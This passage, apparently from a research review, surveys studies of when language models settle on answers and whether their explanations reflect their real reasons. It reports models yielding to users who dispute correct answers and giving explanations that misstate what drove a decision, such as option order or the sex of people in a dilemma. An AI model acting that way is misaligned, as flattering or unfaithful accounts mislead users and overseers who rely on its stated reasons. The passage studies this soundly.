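| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 3.40 | 847 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.26 | 148 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.14 | 647 |

Datta and colleagues report about three short-lived changes per reasoning trace for multiple-choice and numeric questions. Individual models averaged 1.0 to 2.3 changes on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 to 5.8 on numeric ones.

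They also report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions overall. But the rate was about 2% for tool choices and 81% for numeric questions, so the paper's title fits the tool choices much better than the numeric questions.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the sentence after which a model's confidence in its forced answer rises most. With gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled suddenly. The largest rise came, on average, after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark.

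Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than task difficulty, which seems to conflict with the difference between MMLU and GPQA. However, they left out every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easiest questions, where early settling is most likely. Their benchmarks were also all fairly demanding, with problems in mathematics, logic and graduate science.

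To test whether text after the boundary where the model settles on its answer matters, researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. This comparison is biased towards making the later changes look less harmful, because the model still had all of its correct earlier work when the later numbers were changed, but had nothing after the boundary to correct the earlier errors. Text that the model doesn't need can still mislead it, since 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong.

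### How far to trust a forced answer

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether the wording of the forced-answer request matters. They gave two models the same partial reasoning, followed by one of two requests for an answer. The two requests produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording produced noticeably more accurate answers, so many of the early answers seem to have depended on how the researchers asked.

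A model may repeat an answer at several checks and still change it later. In one mathematics problem, a DeepSeek model gave 37 at ten checks in a row and then reached the correct answer, 46. Across 500 such problems, the first answer it repeated three times in a row was right only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for its final answers. This matters for the results of Datta and colleagues, who used one wording for each type of task. Some of the short-lived changes they counted may have come from the interruption, and some early answers may look more settled than they were.

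*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an answer that a model can give when interrupted from a settled answer, which stays the same at every later check.

Another way around the problem is to let the model continue from partway through its reasoning. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used problems with several valid solutions, cut the reasoning at nine points, sampled 16 continuations from each, and counted how many ended with the original answer. Agreement with that answer rose over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model first tried out a value, so the model had not fixed its solution at the start.

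Models that choose actions also tend to settle on one partway through their reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a median of 50.6% of the reasoning came after the preferred action had stopped changing. The chance that the preference would change by the next check fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth.

### Replies that don't match what came before

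A model can also settle on an answer in its reasoning and then give a different one in its reply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, looked at what happens when a user questions a correct answer without offering new evidence. With thinking on, when Qwen3-32B first gave in on a multiple-choice question, its reasoning still supported the correct answer about half the time. With thinking off, this fell to 13–15%. The figure for thinking on is imprecise because the model rarely gave in, but it shows that an experimenter can't always tell from the reasoning which answer the user will see.

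A model's explanation of how it got an answer can fail to match its computation even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

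The school method is a correct way to get 95, but it isn't what the researchers found inside the model. A user could ask for that explanation in simpler or more technical words and get a different description of the same sum, which the model has already finished.

Other models also seem to add in ways few people would describe. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating positions on the helix.

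### What this predicts for explanation modes

The earlier formula for the probability of an answer sums over every text *r* that the model might write first. If the answer settles before the model writes *r*, its probability given *r* is the same for every explanation the model is likely to write. That probability can then come out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to one, so changing the explanation between modes should not affect the answer. If the answer settles late, different explanations can lead to different answers, so a mode that shortens or simplifies the explanation may cause a flip.

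Suppose a model recalls a capital city correctly 95% of the time in step-by-step mode and 93% in brief mode, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The excess disagreement is 0.02², or 0.04%. If it solves the pen problem 90% of the time in step-by-step mode and 30% in brief mode, again with only one wrong answer, the excess disagreement is 0.6², or 36%. On this account, answers the model settles on early should usually stay the same when the mode changes, while those it settles on late should change more often.

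But the prompt sets the mode before the model settles on an answer, so the model could settle early on different answers in step-by-step and brief modes. Results from Cox and colleagues suggest that this happens. For the largest Qwen model, the probe predicted the step-by-step answers about anachronisms almost perfectly before the steps began (AUC 1.000 after rounding). Yet accuracy was 87.0% with steps and 75.2% when the model answered directly. Unless unreadable replies account for the gap, at least 11.8% of the answers differed between the two modes. The worked examples in the two prompts also differed, which may have caused some of the changes.

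Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the prediction. The closest is *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which put a walk-or-drive question like Jo's to an open-weight model in five prompt formats, with thinking on and off. In each of the ten conditions, the model wrongly chose walking in 85% to 100% of 20 sampled runs, so the excess disagreement between any two conditions is at most about 2%.

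We would expect the same wrong answer in every format if the model settled early, but the model could also reach that answer late each time. The formats changed the role, the structure of the reply and the information about the user, but none asked for an expert-level or simple explanation. The test also used only one question. In Jo's own experiment, Claude's answer to a similar question changed completely with the prompt.

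The figures from Datta and colleagues don't resolve the question either. When the forced answer never changed, the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so measuring early settling is the same as measuring agreement between those two conditions.

A proper test would measure them separately. An experimenter could use step-by-step runs, with at least two wordings of the forced-answer request, to find when each answer settles. The next step would be to ask the same questions many times in brief, expert-level and simple modes. The experimenter would learn little from easy questions, since their answers tend to settle early and be right in every mode. Questions that the model gets wrong in step-by-step mode would be the most informative. If the prediction holds, wrong answers that settle early should persist across modes more often than those that settle late.

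## What a changed answer shows about explanation and decision

Knowing when an answer settles would not show how the answer relates to the explanation. An answer that settles early could come with an explanation that names what decided it or one that the model made up afterwards. The common question of whether the explanation and the decision come from "one process" has at least three meanings, and each needs different evidence.

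### Three meanings of "one process"

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace a washing machine. The user mentions that the machine is 12 years old, the repair would cost £180 and a neighbour has just bought a new one. The chatbot answers "replace" and explains that a machine of that age will probably break down again soon.

"One process" could mean that the same network wrote the answer and the explanation. This is true of almost every reply, so it tells us very little. (One exception is the summary of Claude's hidden reasoning, which a different model writes.)

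It could also mean that the same internal computation led to both. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one network produced both the sum and the description of carrying the 1, but the description didn't match how the network had computed the sum.

Or it could mean that the explanation is faithful, in that it gives the reasons that determined the answer. For example, if the advice changes to "repair" when the machine is 2 years old, but stays the same when the user leaves out the neighbour, then the machine's age was a reason for the advice and the neighbour wasn't.

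An explanation can give the right reasons even if the model computed it separately from the decision. Most people judge old appliances by their age, so a model that writes the usual explanation will often be right about its own decision too. An explanation can also give the wrong reasons even if it shares a computation with the decision. For example, an internal state that represents "old appliance" might make "replace" more likely and also produce a stock phrase about electricity bills, even though electricity had no effect on the answer.

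Someone deciding whether to follow a model's advice mainly needs the reasons it gives to be right, however the model arrived at them. But if those reasons are right only because they are the usual ones, they may be wrong for an unusual question. A researcher who wants to rely on explanations in new situations therefore also has to study how the model produces its answers.

### Four accounts of how they are related

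A model that explains before it answers may work out the answer by writing the explanation. If so, asking for the answer first should change the answer whenever the model can't reach it without writing, because the model has no explanation to draw on yet.

The model may also decide first and then produce an explanation that fits the decision. Whether the answer or the explanation comes first in the reply should then make little difference, because the model has its answer before it writes either. If an experimenter forces a different answer, the explanation should change to support that answer.

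A third possibility is that the answer and the explanation draw on a common internal state. While processing the question, the network might represent the machine as too old to be worth repairing, and this state might lead to both separately. Which comes first should again make little difference, but in this case the explanation gives real reasons for the answer.

Finally, different requests may trigger different procedures. A request for a brief answer might lead the model to recall common advice about old appliances, while a request for steps might lead it to compare costs. The answers could then differ even if the model did not use the text it had written. Any of the other accounts could still be true of each procedure.

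| Account | Answer-first and explanation-first replies | Effect of editing the explanation before the answer | Effect of changing the instruction but not the text | Does the explanation predict answers to altered questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation produces the answer | Differ on harder questions | Answer follows the edit | Small | Yes, if it came first |
| Explanation fitted to the answer | Agree | Small | Small | Only if the invented reasons happen to be right |
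| Common internal state | Agree | Small | Small | Yes |
| Different procedures | Can differ | Depends on the procedure | Can be large | Perhaps only within the same mode |

Counting flips between the two orders uses only the second column. Frequent flips suggest that the explanation produces the answer or that the requests call up different procedures, while agreement suggests that the explanation is fitted to the answer or that both come from a common state. The count can't distinguish between the two accounts in either pair. More than one account may apply to the same model, since probe results suggest that models settle some answers before they write and work out others as they write.

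### Why consistency is a poor test of honesty

We can't tell whether an explanation is genuine or made up just from whether the answer stays the same in every mode.

A model that uses its written steps to reach an answer will sometimes answer differently without them. If it solves the pen problem far more often with steps than in brief mode, its answers change because writing the steps helps it find the solution.

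A model might recommend a new washing machine whenever the user mentions that a neighbour has bought one, but cite the machine's age in expert mode and the repair cost in simple mode. Its cross-mode agreement would be 100%, yet neither explanation would mention the neighbour's purchase, which is the real reason. Models can also agree across conditions because they repeat a mistake, as they did when they accepted impossible statistics with and without reasoning.

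The strength of the evidence from a result depends on how likely that result is under each account. Suppose that on easy questions the modes agree 97% of the time if the explanation produces the answer, and 99% of the time if the model fits the explanation to the answer afterwards. Agreement on one question then favours the second account by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02. If the rates on harder questions are 50% and 95%, the factor is 1.9. But a common internal state might also produce 95% agreement, so even a long run of hard questions wouldn't show whether the explanations were fitted or genuine.

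### How much of the change comes from the text

The total effect of a mode is everything that changes when a user asks for, say, steps instead of a brief answer. Part of this effect comes through the text the model writes before its answer, and the rest comes from the instruction itself.

These are the two places where the mode enters the earlier formula. An experimenter can separate them by taking the text *r* from one mode and the instruction from the other:

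P(*a* | step-by-step text, brief instruction) = Σ P(*r* | *x*, step by step) × P(*a* | *x*, brief, *r*).

The experimenter collects explanations that the model wrote in step-by-step mode, pastes each one under a brief-mode instruction as if the model had just written it, and lets the model finish the reply.

Suppose the question is: "A recipe for 6 people uses 450 grams of flour. Nadia is baking for 10 and has 600 grams. How much more does she need?" In step-by-step mode, the model writes that each person needs 450 ÷ 6 = 75 grams, so ten people need 75 × 10 = 750 grams. The experimenter pastes these two steps but leaves out the subtraction, because a model given the final answer of 150 could just copy it.

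The table shows how often two invented models might get the right answer.

| Instruction | Text before the answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | None | 40% | 40% |
| Brief | The two steps | 85% | 45% |
| Step by step | None | 45% | 85% |
| Step by step | The two steps | 90% | 90% |

The total effect is 50 percentage points for both models. With model A, pasting the steps under the brief instruction adds 45 points, and changing the instruction adds the other 5. With model B, the steps add 5 points and the instruction adds 45. Model B's steps are correct but contribute little to its success. Someone who compared only ordinary brief and step-by-step replies would see just the first and last rows, which are identical for the two models.

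The effects of the text and the instruction can't always be separated this cleanly. If the four results were 40%, 45%, 45% and 90%, the steps would add 5 points under the brief instruction but 45 under the step-by-step one. Most of the gain would then come from combining the text and the instruction, and the experimenter should report both the 5-point and the 45-point gains.

A long explanation under a request for brevity is also an unusual prompt, and that alone may affect the answer. Pasting irrelevant text of the same length would help measure this. Hidden reasoning would need the same treatment as the visible text, so the experiment is easiest on open-weight models. The effects of the instruction and the text can't be separated in the housing survey, because both changed together.

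### Editing explanations and questions

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut explanations short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. As Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) describe the test in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, an unchanged answer suggested that the model had reached it before writing the explanation, so the explanation could more easily be unfaithful.

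In the flour problem, an experimenter could change 75 grams to 80 and the total to 800. If the model then answers 200, it has used the edited text. If it still answers 150, it may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one.

This kind of test also can't show whether an explanation gives the real reasons for the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decided. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it can still accurately describe how the model decided.

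Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, changed the prompt instead of the explanation. In one test, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one always came first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that supported it.

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model judged the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" plausible, saying that throw-ins are common in football. After the two answer options swapped places, it judged the sentence implausible, saying that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options. The example includes only one reply for each order, though, so some of the difference could be sampling noise.

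In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models for explanations that were easy to check. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant for a senior software role. The user asks for a small edit to the CV that would change the answer to "yes", and the model replaces the applicant's biology degree with one in computer science. The user then pastes the edited CV into a new conversation. If the model now answers "yes", the explanation is consistent with its behaviour.

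Passing this check shows that a different degree is enough to change the decision, but not that the biology degree was the main reason for the rejection, since ten more years of experience might also have changed the decision.

Madsen and colleagues also asked for lists of important words and for versions of the text with those words blacked out. On film reviews, the most faithful form of explanation was the edited text for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and the blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. The pattern differed on other tasks. These results show that faithfulness can depend on the kind of explanation requested, although these forms are not the same as brief or expert-level explanations.

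### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a model's answer, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 18 models, the newest from late 2025. Most questions described a person, such as a heart patient or an employee, and asked for a yes/no prediction. The rest were dilemmas about self-driving cars.

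Each test had four steps:

1. The model being tested answered a question and explained its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, received that question and answer, and predicted how the first model would answer an altered question. Outside the dilemmas, the two questions differed in no more than two details.
3. The predictor made the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers compared both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

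They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The normalised gain is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. Across all 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. To estimate how much this mattered, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and scored an ideal predictor that always chose the most common answer. Its normalised gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Sampling noise therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's.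 The rest includes the effects of both unfaithful explanations and mistakes by the predictors.

The size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. The normalised gain, calculated from average accuracies, was about 24% for GPT-5 mini and about 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, the two strongest predictors, and about a third for the three weaker ones. Stronger predictors may already infer much of the information in the explanation.

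Some explanations may have made prediction harder. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after receiving the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their measure doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

In one clearer case, GPT-5.2 had to choose for a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A preference for saving the women would explain both choices, but the principle can't. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could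 have produced either reversal.

Of the seven sets of questions, the dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6.0%, and the questions about diabetes had the highest, at 42.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4%.

The researchers also prompted Qwen3-32B to answer as a generic assistant, a professional such as a physician, or a specialist such as a cardiologist. The gains on three sets of questions were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, and did not differ significantly. These figures don't show whether the answers changed with the role, and the researchers did not ask for brief or simple explanations.

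### Whether models know their own reasons

Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, even one unrelated to the model's decision. Without an explanation, predictors too often expected the altered question to get a different answer. When the answer had stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake on 35.4% of questions without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Almost any text supporting the original answer might reduce this error.

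Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for up to three leading models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage of own explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
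| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. But other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the same gain. Since the predictors were already right about 72% of the time, the advantage was at most about one extra correct prediction in 100.

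The rest of the gain may still be real. Models that learn from similar data may decide in similar ways, so one model's explanation can be true of another. In one case, though, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave but explained it differently. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude mentioned salary, position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's details to show a longer time at the company and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

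Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Part of it could come from hidden reasoning, but the Gemma models had none and still showed a small advantage. It could also come from general habits. A model that tends to give salary a lot of weight may also tend to write about salary, without using any information about how it reached a particular answer. To test this, researchers could swap in an explanation from another run in which the same model gave the same answer. If that explanation worked just as well, general habits would be enough to account for the advantage.

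Psychologists had a similar debate about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their judgements and instead infer a plausible cause. When shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, they tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson also reported that outside observers often guess the same reasons that participants give, much as other models' explanations were almost as useful as a model's own. The comparison is limited because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a chatbot can write its explanation first and use it to reach the answer. A language model also learns how to explain decisions from text written by people, so it could produce human-sounding reasons whether or not it infers anything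 about itself. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that the reasons people infer can be correct.

### Doubts about testing explanations

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call models' self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that models have no access to the processes that generate their answers, that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because of flattery, bias or invention.

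The claim about access may be too strong. When a transformer writes an explanation after an answer, it can use the activations it computed for the earlier tokens, so some information about the decision could still be available. Claude's description of addition suggests that a model doesn't always use it. The advantage of a model's own explanations in the swapping test suggests that it sometimes might, but general habits could also explain that advantage.

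If asking for an explanation changes a chatbot's answer, the explanation may be faithful to the new answer but not to the one the model would have given without the request. A user who wants the reasons for a brief answer should therefore ask for them in a second message, after the model has answered. The request then can't change the original answer, though this doesn't guarantee that the explanation will be true.

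Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise tests that alter a question and check whether the answer changes. An experimenter who runs each version only once could mistake sampling noise for a reason the explanation left out.

Small changes in punctuation or spacing can also affect answers. If removing a comma changes the recommendation, the comma influenced the model, but no ordinary explanation would mention it. Researchers who test faithfulness have to decide whether such influences count as reasons, and should at least measure how often meaningless edits change the answer. These problems make a single failed test hard to interpret. They do less damage to Mayne and colleagues' main result, because noise in the answers would make every explanation less useful for prediction.

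### Whether longer explanations are more faithful

A longer explanation can include more of the real reasons for an answer, but also more details that had no effect on it. Siegel and colleagues studied this trade-off in 75 models. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word. They gave the models that could follow instructions five versions of the prompt, which either asked for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" or set no length.

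In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a description of a teacher warning her students supported the statement that she wanted them to enjoy a field trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the new word. In another example, calling a building "greyish" changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention that word.

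Counting how many of the influential words appear in the explanation isn't enough, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. An alternative is to calculate the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. However, this tends to favour brief explanations when few of the inserted words change the answer, for example 20 of 1,000.

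| Explanation | Mentions of the 20 words that mattered | Mentions of the 980 that didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8 (40%) | 49 (5%) | 0.21 |
| Long | 16 (80%) | 294 (30%) | 0.15 |

The long explanations mention twice as many of the real influences, and the gap between the two percentages is wider (50 points, compared with 35). They still get a lower correlation because they also mention so many of the 980 irrelevant words. Siegel and colleagues found this bias in Qwen2.5-72B's results, where concise explanations appeared more faithful. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of the inserted words had changed the answer.

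Their preferred score combines the results for all lengths and measures how well mentions separate the words that mattered from those that didn't. It ranges from 0.5 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). The invented figures above would score 0.79. By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern among the Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among the commercial ones.

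Siegel and colleagues also tested both orders. The models tended to be more confident in their answers when the explanation came first. This would happen if the explanation produced the answer, but also if any text arguing for an option made the model more likely to choose it.

They point out that a good model might appear faithful on their common-sense questions without describing its own decision. If a problem has one natural solution, the explanation that sounds right to people will usually match what the model did. The word-matching method also misses synonyms and would count "this word is irrelevant" as a mention.

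### When moral reasons and choices don't match

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral reasons 13 models gave with the choices they made. The models responded to six dilemmas in three ways: directly, step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Other models then sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which range from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

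The graders placed 86% of the responses in the two highest stages. The average stage was 5.20 for direct responses, 5.48 for step-by-step ones and 5.61 for the philosopher role. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the prompt had no significant effect (*p* = 0.15), but this doesn't rule out a small one, and nearly all scores were close to the maximum. The six stages may also be too broad to capture changes in reasons, since Samway and colleagues found that models gave different kinds of reasons before and after deciding. The results don't show how often the recommended action changed between prompts.

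For most models, the stage of the reasoning was related to the chosen action. The overall association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for actions the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and suggest that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without changing how they decide.

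It isn't clear that an action can have a stage. Kohlberg classified the reasons people gave, and reasons at any stage could support either stealing a drug for a dying spouse or refusing to steal it. The apparent mismatch may therefore depend on how the researchers classified the actions. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism from the models' responses alone, and that their graders may favour high-minded language. Swapping the men and women in the self-driving-car dilemma is a more direct test, because it checks the stated principle against the model's next choice without assigning a stage to an action.
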